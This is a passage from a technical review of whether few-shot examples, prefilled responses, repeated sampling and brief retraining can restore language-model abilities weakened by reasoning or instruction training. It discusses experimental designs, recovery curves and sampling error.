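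The researchers varied how long the models reasoned, from no reasoning to several thousand tokens. They measured the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades. Without examples, the error of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini grew as they reasoned for longer, while the other models gave mixed results. When Claude Opus 4 answered immediately, its predictions mostly followed study time. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted the grades much less well than study time did.

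Every model made smaller errors when given 8 or 16 examples, each containing a different student's details and actual grade. In eight of the nine models, the error no longer changed much with the length of the reasoning, but o3-mini still got worse as it reasoned longer. Claude Opus 4's predictions now stayed strongly correlated with study time however long it reasoned.

Part of this looks like recovery of an ability the model already had. Claude Opus 4 gave sensible weight to study time when it answered without thinking, so longer reasoning must have drawn it away from a judgement it could already make. But the examples also contained new information. Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on those students' grades. If two students with nearly the same habits got 7.1 and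 7.4, a model can answer 7.2 without weighing the importance of study against that of sleep.

Shuffling the grades among the example students would help to separate the two effects. If predictions still followed study time, the examples would have worked as a reminder, and if not, the models must have been relying on the grades. The study doesn't include this check. It also has no parent models, so it offers no evidence about abilities that reasoning training weakened.

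### Three examples for a chess player

An informal case is easier to interpret in one respect, because nobody can learn to play chess well from three moves. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises tests by the blogger Dynomight in which most language models, including OpenAI's chat models, played terribly. The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation.

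Dynomight then tried to improve GPT-4o's play by changing the prompt. The changes that helped most were including three examples of a game so far with a suitable reply, and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. With careful prompting, GPT-4o became almost as good as the older model.

GPT-4o must have learned most of its chess in training. Willison notes that GPT-4's pretraining data included records of games between players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. A completion model receives a chess game as a list of moves to continue, as in those records. A chat model receives the same list inside a conversation, and the examples may have helped GPT-4o treat the task as continuing a game.

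It is less clear that chat training caused the initial weakness. GPT-4o was not trained from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so comparing them has the same flaw as comparing DeepSeek's distilled models with the Qwen assistants. In a forum discussion of the tests, *Rauno's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that Dynomight had prompted base models with an instruction instead of a game record to continue. The base models' scores may therefore have been too low to serve as a baseline.

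### Tests with the true parent

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave the same examples to the instruction-tuned and base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, so each tuned model was compared with the base model it came from. They also tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best, so a poor format is less likely to explain a low score.

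Few-shot examples can serve two purposes. One is capability elicitation, where the examples bring out something the model already knows, such as how to answer a factual question. The other has been called in-context steerability, where the model has to adjust to information that only the examples contain, such as how one particular person answers survey questions.

In 24 comparisons across eight tests of general capability, the tuned models were significantly more accurate than their base versions in eight and less accurate in two. But in 76 comparisons on tasks that required steering, they were significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in seven.

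Accuracy understates the difference between the tuned and base models. In one task, the models predicted a person's next answer on the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. The tuned Gemma model was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for its base version. But its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base model. The base model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 22%, while the tuned model gave it less than 2%. The tuned model put far too much probability on its own guess, even with the person's earlier answers in the prompt.

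In a recovery test, examples may still bring out a skill that a tuned model already has, but work poorly when they have to override its habits. Keeping to a word limit probably involves both, since the model can count words and write briefly but may have to set aside a tendency to explain at length. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning gives models strong expectations that are hard to shift with examples, though they didn't test this explanation.

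Their study doesn't measure recovery, however, because it reports only average scores over prompts with at least one example. Without a zero-shot score, we can't tell how much the examples helped either model. The study also concerns instruction tuning rather than reasoning training, except perhaps for Qwen3-14B, whose tuned version probably had both.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether few-shot examples can recover abilities that reasoning training appears to suppress. A direct test would give the same numbers of examples to a reasoning-trained model and to the exact model it was trained from, on a skill that the training weakened.

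*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a design that comes close to testing few-shot recovery. It puts base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of a model through the same few-shot procedure, and the reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The procedure allows only answers that fit a fixed grammar, so that the base model doesn't fail on format alone. But the task is to infer a rule from examples, so it tests learning rather than recovery of a lost ability.

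Researchers could run the missing test with public models. s1.1-32B is a good candidate because its parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is known, and Zhao and colleagues measured a 40-point gap between them on IFEval. With 541 prompts, the gain from examples would have a standard error of at most about 3 points. That is less than 0.1 on the recovery ratio for a 40-point gap, but 0.6 for a 5-point gap, which would make the ratio almost uninformative.

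## How recovery changes with the number of examples

Whether a test finds a recovery can depend on the number of examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small instruction-tuned model, sort news articles into four categories. It scored 0.525 without examples, 0.865 with one and 0.553 with eight. A test that used only eight examples would have missed most of the recovery seen with one.

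A recovery test needs to score both the reasoning-trained model and the model it was trained from at several numbers of examples. Most published curves of score against number of examples come from models without reasoning training, or from reasoning models on tasks that reasoning training should improve.

### Measuring the curve

A practical series is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, then 32 or more if the prompts fit in the context window. Doubling the number each time puts most of the measurements at low counts, where a sudden jump would show. The test questions should stay the same at every count, as in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, where gains level off gradually between 0 and 32 examples.

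Each larger set of examples should contain the smaller one. If the two-example prompt uses examples A and B, the four-example prompt should use A, B, C and D, so that nothing changes except the added examples. But A may be an unusually good example, so the tester should repeat the series with about five random draws, and try some of the draws in more than one order. The parent model should get the same prompts. Five draws at five counts, plus one zero-shot run, make 26 runs per model. For two models and IFEval's 541 prompts, that is about 28,000 responses.

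For each number of examples, the tester should also record how many responses ran out of tokens and how many had no readable answer, since both numbers can change as the prompt gets longer.

### What each explanation predicts

If examples mainly show the model which task or answer format the tester wants, the score should jump after one or two and then level off. If the model has to learn a rule from the examples, the score should climb slowly, because each example eliminates only some of the possible rules. If long prompts distract the model, the score should rise and then fall.

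LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, shows the first two shapes. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested it on two tasks, using pairs such as "China->Beijing" and no instructions. When the task was to name a country's capital, one example raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and further examples added little. The model had already learned many capitals, but without an example the prompt didn't indicate that the answer should be one. The other task was to output 1 for strings of at least six characters and 0 for shorter ones. Guessing would score 50%, and accuracy passed 80% only with more than seven examples.

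Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe such curves with a formula. It treats the model as choosing between tasks it knows. Each task starts with a prior probability, and every example shifts probability towards the tasks that predict it best. With two candidate tasks, the expected probability of the right answer after n examples is

p(n) = (ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn))

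Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the wanted task, and P₊ is the probability of the right answer if the model does that task. ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for a competing habit, and K measures how much the model learns from each example.

In these terms, suppressing an ability lowers ρ₊, because the model becomes less likely to attempt the task. Erasing it lowers P₊, because the model does the task badly even when it attempts it. The table uses invented values, with K = 1 and P₋ = 0.1.

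| Examples | Parent (ρ₊ = 0.5, P₊ = 0.8) | Suppressed (ρ₊ = 0.01, P₊ = 0.8) | Largely erased (ρ₊ = 0.5, P₊ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The suppressed model starts lowest but catches up with its parent as examples are added, while the model that has largely lost the ability levels off at 0.30. The score at which a model levels off may therefore distinguish a suppressed ability from a lost one better than the size of the first jump does.

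Arora and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning changes the priors or the knowledge. They trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one. Light fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left most of the models' knowledge of the other sources intact. Heavier fine-tuning reduced that knowledge too, much as Luo and colleagues found with their artificial grammar.

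### Why the shape isn't proof

A jump in performance after one example doesn't prove that the whole ability was already there. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small models on fragments of longer chains. A model might learn that B is A plus 1 and, separately, that C is B plus 2, without ever seeing all three letters together. It then had to write out a whole chain, such as A=100, B=101, C=103.

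Without examples, the models calculated individual values correctly but almost never listed the letters of the chain in the right order. One worked example raised accuracy sharply in models whose training fragments were long enough. These models had already learned the arithmetic in training, but they got the order of the full chain from the example. A sudden jump in accuracy can therefore partly reflect new learning from the example if the missing information is easy to copy.

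Some of these models then got worse with a second example. Yin and Wang suggest that further examples added no information about the order and just added more text unlike the training data, because the example chains were longer than any training fragment. The decline disappeared on test chains closer in length to the fragments. Unfamiliar examples may therefore cause performance to fall as more are added, even if the prompt is short.

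Recovery can also be slow when the model already has the ability, so a slow climb doesn't prove learning. In Arora and colleagues' formula, the wanted task becomes as likely as the competing habit after ln(ρ₋/ρ₊) / (K ln(P₊/P₋)) examples. For the suppressed model in the table, that is 2.2 examples with K = 1. If each example has only a fifth of the effect (K = 0.2), it is 11.

A flat curve can mean that the model is too weak to learn from the examples. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, small models with arbitrary labels did about equally well at every number of examples, while large models improved as the number grew. When familiar labels were assigned at random, so that the examples could only help the model recognize the task, the curves stayed largely flat for both. On a classification test, the tester can run the series again with random labels. If the model's advantage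 with correct labels over random ones grows with the number of examples, it is using the pairings of inputs and labels.

A formula can fit the curve without identifying its cause. Arora and colleagues' formula, which assumes that the model chooses between tasks, had an average relative error of 0.163 across seven instruction-tuned models. Three formulas without that assumption had errors of 0.160 to 0.168, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models choose between tasks in this way.

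### Five models and one news test

Dwivedi and Soni tested five models on the same 200 news articles. None of the models is confirmed to have lost abilities through reasoning training. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the four categories. Missed articles and false matches both lower a category's F1, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
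|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Dwivedi and Soni conclude that Llama 3.1 8B could already classify the articles but needed an example of the answer format. This is plausible because one example shows only one of the four categories and can hardly have taught the model the other three. But they don't report how many of the model's zero-shot responses their program failed to read, so the responses may have been correct but in a format the program couldn't read.

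They suggest, less convincingly, that performance collapsed at eight examples because the prompt overwhelmed the model's context capacity. Eight short news items take up only several hundred tokens, and the model accepts about 128,000. The choice of examples may matter more. Only the eight-example set could show the four categories equally often, and they tested just one set at each count, always ordered by category, so another set of eight might not have caused a collapse.

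The original scoring program often failed to read Llama 3.3 70B's answers. With five examples, it found no category in 76% of the responses and gave the model a score of 0.256. A corrected program reduced these failures to 2% and raised the score to 0.785. After the correction, the model scored lowest with two examples instead of five.

Even the corrected curve is doubtful. The paper gives a long sentence ending in "World" as an example of a response that the original program missed, but the program, as printed, searches the whole response for a category name and would have found it. The sentence is also longer than the 20 tokens the models were allowed, so the response should have stopped before reaching "World". The corrected program records the first category name it finds, so it would record Business for a response that mentioned "business" before giving Sports as its answer. Wrongly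 recorded answers could therefore still account for some of the dip at low example counts.

### How much of a curve is noise

With 200 items and 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Dwivedi and Soni resampled their articles and got a 95% interval of 0.461 to 0.589 for Llama 3.1 8B without examples, which implies a similar standard error of about 3.3 points. Llama's rise to 0.865 with examples is far too large to be noise, but Gemini's rise from 0.886 to 0.922 could easily be. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

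Competition tests are much noisier. On a 30-problem AIME test, each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error at 50% accuracy is 9.1 points. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* reports that one example works best, based on a test of this size.

A recovery test compares two gains, so it combines the errors of four scores. On 200 items, if the errors are independent, the difference between the trained model's gain and its parent's has a standard error of about 7 points, so the trained model would have to gain about 14 points more than its parent to give clear evidence. On IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error is at most about 4.3 points and the required difference about 9. Using the same questions in every run usually lowers these figures, because hard questions tend to be hard in every condition.

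Picking the highest point on the curve introduces another error. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at all six example counts. If the errors are independent, the highest of the six measured scores will be about 1.27 standard errors too high on average, or 4.5 points with 200 items. To avoid this, the tester can choose the best count on half the items and report the score on the other half.

### Reasoning models with up to 128 examples

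Chung and colleagues tested models with 16 to 128 worked examples. On mathematics and questions about detective stories, ordinary instruction-tuned models gave unstable results and often got worse as examples were added. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models improved more steadily in mathematics. The study doesn't compare these models with the ones they were trained from. It also starts at 16 examples, so it can't show whether performance jumps after one or two.

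The table gives the percentage of number theory problems solved, averaged over five random orders of the examples. The "own" solutions are each model's first attempts, whether right or wrong.

| Model and source of the solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, dataset | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, own | 89.3 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, dataset | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
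| Qwen3-8B, own | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, from Qwen3-14B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |

The larger model improved at every step, while the smaller one peaked at 64 examples with its own or the dataset's solutions. Chung and colleagues argue that models benefit most from solutions they can easily follow, which are usually their own. But Qwen3-8B did better with the stronger model's solutions than with its own at 16 and 32 examples, and its own worked better only at 64. A model's own text may therefore have no advantage in a recovery test with no more than 16 examples.

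Extra examples didn't help every reasoning model. On the detective questions, Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% with 16 examples to 72.7% with 128. On geometry, GPT-5.2 stayed between 74.7% and 76.0% at every count when the dataset's solutions were given in their original order. With 64 examples, an order in which topic or method changed more gradually from one example to the next raised its score by 5.4 points. A tester who changed the order along with the number of examples could easily mistake the effect of the order for an effect of the number.

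The order mattered even more for Llama-3.1-8B. With 32 of the dataset's geometry solutions, it averaged 22.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across five orders. With 32 of its own solutions, all wrong, it averaged 35.9%, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Adding more of these, up to 90, made almost no difference. The wrong solutions can't have taught it correct geometry, so their familiar style or format probably explains most of their advantage.

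Chung and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models learn methods from the examples. They kept the geometry questions and answers but replaced the reasoning in every example with the reasoning from the first. When each example kept its own reasoning, going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.6% to 67.0% and Qwen3-14B's from 66.2% to 73.1%. With the repeated reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score still rose from 57.6% to 65.8%, and Qwen3-14B's from 67.0% to 70.6%.

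They interpret the lower scores at 128 examples as evidence that the models learned from the matching reasoning. But about 87% of the smaller model's gain and half of the larger model's remained without matching reasoning. The gaps are 1.3 and 2.5 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points on the 479 geometry problems. The models may have learned some methods from the examples, but this experiment is weak evidence that they did.

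Increasing the number of geometry examples from 16 to 128 also shortened Qwen3-14B's thinking blocks by 24% on average, while its accuracy rose. If long reasoning is part of why a trained model breaks instructions, examples could help just by shortening it. A recovery test should therefore record the length of the thinking block at each number of examples.

### Ten examples of unusual arithmetic

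In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow an instruction that conflicts with a habit. They told two Gemini and two DeepSeek models, including one reasoning model from each family, to add before multiplying, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20 instead of 11. Accuracy levelled off at around ten examples and in most cases declined beyond 50.

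Exact scores are published only for zero and ten examples, but they show how much the choice of examples matters when their number is fixed. The table gives accuracy in percent on one set of 200 expressions. "Errors" are corrected examples of expressions the model had got wrong, and "simpler errors" come from an easier set.

| Model | No examples | 10 random | 10 errors | 10 simpler errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
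| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.0 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek chat | 33.8 | 39.0 | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 67.5 | 66.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |

Ten random examples did not improve the accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model, while ten simpler ones raised it by nearly 20 points. The model was run only once per condition, but that gain is several times the sampling error. On the easiest expressions, the random examples lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 80.5%, while the simpler ones left it almost unchanged. If adding examples of one kind doesn't raise accuracy, testers should try simpler ones before concluding that examples can't restore the ability.

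The effect of examples also depended on layout. Gemini's reasoning model did better with examples when each step was on its own line, but improved little or got worse when the steps were in a bracketed list.

### When every added example hurts

In *From Harm to Help*, accuracy fell further with each added example. The examples closely resembled the test questions and were long, at about 7,000 tokens each, compared with an average of at most about 1,000 per example in Chung and colleagues' 128-example prompts. Reasoning models also already give the expected kind of answer on competition mathematics, so showing them the format can help less than it helped Llama 3.1 8B on the news test.

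*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) separates the effect of example length from that of total prompt length. On a DNA translation task, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 31.2% with 64 examples of 100 characters each, but 15.6% with four examples of 1,600 characters each. Both prompts contained the same amount of example text, so total length can't explain the difference. Long sequences may be harder to learn from, though, and four examples show less variety than 64.

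Long examples may affect a parent and its reasoning-trained version differently. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, found that longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500, although on harder problems examples could limit how long the models reasoned. If long examples help a base parent but distract its reasoning-trained version, the gap between their scores will widen even if the ability is only suppressed. The tester should report the length of the examples in tokens as well as their number. If the curve falls as examples are added, the tester should repeat the test with shorter examples of the same skill.

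## Comparing examples with other ways to restore an ability

Suppose a reasoning-trained model keeps breaking word limits that its parent model follows, even with 16 good examples in its prompt. The training may have erased the ability, or the ability may remain and the examples may have failed to bring it out. Trying other remedies can help settle which. If one of them restores the ability without teaching it, the weights still supported it.

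It makes sense to begin with the remedies that change the least, because a remedy that changes more is more likely to supply the ability instead of revealing one the model already has. The first three in the table do not change the model's weights.

| Remedy | What it changes | What else could explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the thinking block | The first few tokens of the response | Very little |
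| Starting with the parent's text | The first part of the response | The text contains part of the answer |
| Sampling many times | The number of attempts | Luck |
| A few training updates | The weights, slightly | The training data taught the skill |
| Longer retraining | The weights, possibly a lot | The model learned the skill again |
| Editing the weights | The weights, often using the parent's | The edit put back what training had erased |

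### Opening the thinking block

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* compares several of these remedies on the same damaged models. It concerns the reverse of the usual case, because the lost ability is reasoning and the cause is later instruction training. Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base first received the same amount of reasoning training, through a LoRA adapter, on the base model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems:

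- The drilled model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the drilled model's 579 problems equally often, but almost always with a new correct solution.

The base model already solved 94.7% of the test problems when it reasoned, so this training mostly taught the models when to reason. The base model opened its thinking block in 39% of its answers, while the drilled and once-trained models did so every time.

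Each model was then trained further on data not meant to teach mathematics. The mildest version was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers. Two stress tests used three times the learning rate for 20 updates, one on some of the same instructions and the other on puzzles with bare answers. The table shows percent accuracy on 221 MATH-500 problems when the thinking block was already open.

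| Model | Before | Everyday instructions | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

Only the drilled model lost much accuracy. The fresh-solution model had seen the same few problems, so the cause was probably repeating the same texts. The effect had the same direction in further runs, but its size varied. After the instruction stress test, the drilled model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained model. Replaying a few of the original solutions during the stress tests, as 6.25% of each batch, reduced the drilled model's accuracy loss by 89% on instructions and 46% on bare answers.

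For the other models, opening the thinking block fully restored the ability. After the instruction stress test, none of the models opened the block on its own, and accuracy on ordinary responses fell to between 22% and 34%. With the block open, the once-trained model still solved 94.7% of the problems, even though the marker that opens it contains no mathematics. A tester who looked only at the ordinary responses would have wrongly concluded that all the models had lost most of their mathematical ability.

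The drilled model often stopped too early even with the block open. After the answer-only stress test, 49% of its responses ended within 100 tokens. One of two methods tested to keep it going was to add the word "Wait" whenever a response ended within 1,024 tokens or without a boxed answer. This raised accuracy from 59.3% to 71.7% after the instruction stress test, but only from 22.5% to 26.1% after the answer-only test.

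The other method was to prevent the model from ending its turn until it had closed its thinking block. In a rerun of the instruction stress test, this raised accuracy from 57.7% to 74.1%, recovering 43% of the loss. After the answer-only stress test, accuracy fell from 23.5% to 19.9%. The model reached the token limit in 97% of those attempts, typically after boxing about 180 answers, and the program scored only the last one. The first boxed answer was correct in 57.5% of attempts, so the measured accuracy understated the recovery.

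Before the "Wait" test, the study set a rule that the ability would count as lost if at least half of the drilled model's extra loss remained. More than half remained, but a few updates of retraining then showed that the ability was still there. Few-shot examples, which the study didn't test, also act only through the prompt, so their failure would be equally weak evidence of erasure.

### Starting the response with the parent's text

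A longer opening can prompt a model to start reasoning and also show it how. In 2026 experiments, researchers used LoRA to train several models for chat rather than reasoning, using other models' answers to everyday prompts. Most of the trained models kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, especially on harder problems.

The researchers think the models had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning and used it badly. Qwen models, for example, usually lay out their solutions with LaTeX and headings, but stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered the Qwen models' scores, so imitation of a weaker model can't be the whole explanation.

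One test of this idea trained a model with two labels in the system prompt, pairing "mode A" with the model's own original answers and "mode B" with another model's answers. Accuracy then fell only in mode B, although both modes used the same weights. General damage to the weights would have lowered accuracy in both. But the mode A data also gave the model practice in its own style, which may have protected its accuracy in that mode. The test therefore shows that the harm can be limited to one context, but not that ordinary training limits it.

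The researchers also started a damaged Qwen model's responses with text that the model had written before the training. Its accuracy improved much faster than that of Llama models given the same openings. An opening can contain useful steps of the solution, which would help any model, so the Llama models served as a control. The control is imperfect because they were poor at mathematics and may have made less use of those steps.

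The same problem arises with word limits. If the parent writes the first 40 words of an answer that may have at most 50, the trained model only has to finish the sentence. The opening should therefore be short, perhaps five or ten words, and the tester should also try the same opening on a model that never followed word limits well.

### Sampling many times

A suppressed ability may still show up in some attempts, so the gap between a trained model and its parent should shrink as both get more attempts. Suppose the parent has a 50% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt and the trained model has a 10% chance. The gap is 40 percentage points with one attempt, about 18 with 16 attempts and almost zero with 64.

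In a study of models trained on other models' answers, increasing the number of attempts at olympiad problems from one to 64 narrowed the gap between a damaged 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and the original, but didn't close it.

Neither half of that result is conclusive. The gap will almost inevitably narrow somewhat once the original model approaches 100%. A gap can also remain at 64 attempts even if the trained model can still solve every problem. If it had a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve only about 47% of them in 64 attempts and would need about 300 attempts per problem to reach 95%.

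Some of the 64 responses on an instruction-following test may meet a word limit by luck. A tester can estimate how often this happens by sampling responses to the same requests without the limit and counting how many would have met it anyway.

### A few training updates

Prompts and repeated sampling had only partial success in these experiments, but brief retraining restored nearly everything. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, the damaged drilled models received a little more reasoning training, on the base model's correct solutions to new problems. These are their accuracies in percent, again with the thinking block open:

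| Model | 0 updates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled, after the instruction stress test | 59.3 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Drilled, after the answer-only stress test | 22.5 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Once-trained, after the instruction stress test | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

Five updates of 32 solutions each (160 in total) closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model after the instruction stress test and 97% after the answer-only stress test. A single update closed 72% of the gap after the instruction stress test. Putting the same 32 solutions in a prompt would have directly compared examples with training.

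The retraining data was mathematical, so it might have taught the model mathematics. The once-trained model didn't improve with the same data, but it had little room to. A second dataset gives better evidence because it contained the base model's reasoning about general chat prompts, only about 1 to 1.5% of which were mathematical word problems. Twenty updates on this data closed 98% and 97% of the two gaps, so the drilled model had evidently kept its mathematical ability and needed only to start reasoning properly again.

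The study also tested a skill that the base model lacked, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved 0.2% of these problems. After 140 updates on 4,480 worked solutions, the once-trained version solved 66.3%. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but learning this skill took far more training than restoring the reasoning did.

Brief retraining also worked in most of the models that had learned from other models' chat answers. The researchers trained these models on chat answers the models had written before the damage, and their mathematics usually recovered quickly, even though the prompts were unrelated to the tests. When the researchers repeated this but trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the Qwen models recovered completely, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly.

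A tester could use the same design for word limits by retraining the model on its parent's answers to ordinary requests that contain no length or format instructions. If the model then follows word limits again, it can't have learned how from the retraining data. The retraining might have made all of its answers shorter, though, so the test should include minimum lengths as well as maximum ones.

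### Revival or new learning

Recovering an ability faster than a model without it could learn it suggests that the ability was already there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by retraining models that seemed to have lost an ability alongside models that had never had it.

Jain and colleagues taught small models to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared exactly one more time than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. The researchers call a small addition like this to an intact ability a wrapper.

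The fine-tuned models seemed to have lost the ability to count "a". But when the learning rate had been low, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved their counts of "a" and worsened their counts of "b". Deleting neurons can't add the ability to count, so these models must have kept it through fine-tuning.

Retraining gave a less clear-cut result. Models that had practised counting "b" during pretraining recovered within about 100 to 1,000 updates. Those with almost no such practice, which relied on the add-one shortcut, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" from the start, but not "a", needed about 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate. Recovery took fewer updates than learning from scratch, but only about a third fewer for the models with almost no practice.

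Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test with models that wrote short stories. They trained some models to stop writing plot twists, then to write them again, and compared them with a model that had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the removal method that left the models level with the comparison model.

| Model | 0 updates | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
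|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

In the first 30 updates, the comparison model gained 19 points from new learning alone, while the other two gained 44 and 32. New learning could therefore account for roughly half of the apparent revival. The percentages are also very rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only a few stories. The training loss is stronger evidence of a revival. In the models that had once written twists, it quickly fell to a level the comparison models never reached.

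Quick retraining shows that a model can regain an ability with little further training from its current weights. To conclude that the weights still contained the ability, a tester needs either data that couldn't have taught it or a comparison model that never had it and learns much more slowly from the same data. Any competent model might learn from 160 examples to end a response with a set phrase, so quick recovery of an ability that simple would prove very little.

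### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually involves far more than a few updates, which makes its results harder to interpret. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with a card game in which a model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test.

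During supervised training, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model kept improving at the original game, but its accuracy with the changed card values peaked early, at checkpoint 140, and then declined. Reinforcement learning recovered part of this loss, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it rarely exceeded the earlier peak.

Jin and colleagues explain these limits by arguing that the model learns little from rewards when almost all of its attempts fail or almost all succeed. In their experiment, recovery worked when the model solved about 40 to 80% of the training problems. So reinforcement learning may fail to restore an ability because the model has too few successes to reinforce.

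They also tested actual reasoning training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These are its scores on some other tests, in percent:

| Test | Best early checkpoint | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
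| SuperGPQA | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Average of all six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

On average, reinforcement learning recovered 85% of the lost points. But this figure includes MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, where scores rose well above their earlier levels. Counting each test only up to its earlier score lowers the average recovery to 50%. On IFEval, which had the largest loss, recovery was only 2%.

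The reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, so it did little to reinforce following format instructions. The IFEval result therefore doesn't show that the ability was gone. The drop in scores may also be somewhat overstated, because the earlier scores come from the checkpoint that scored best on these tests.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026), reinforcement learning more than restored the accuracy a model had lost through training on flawed solutions. The researchers trained OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on GSM8K solutions and deliberately inserted errors into some of them. Accuracy (the share of problems solved in two attempts) was 43.6% after training on correct solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60% in both cases.

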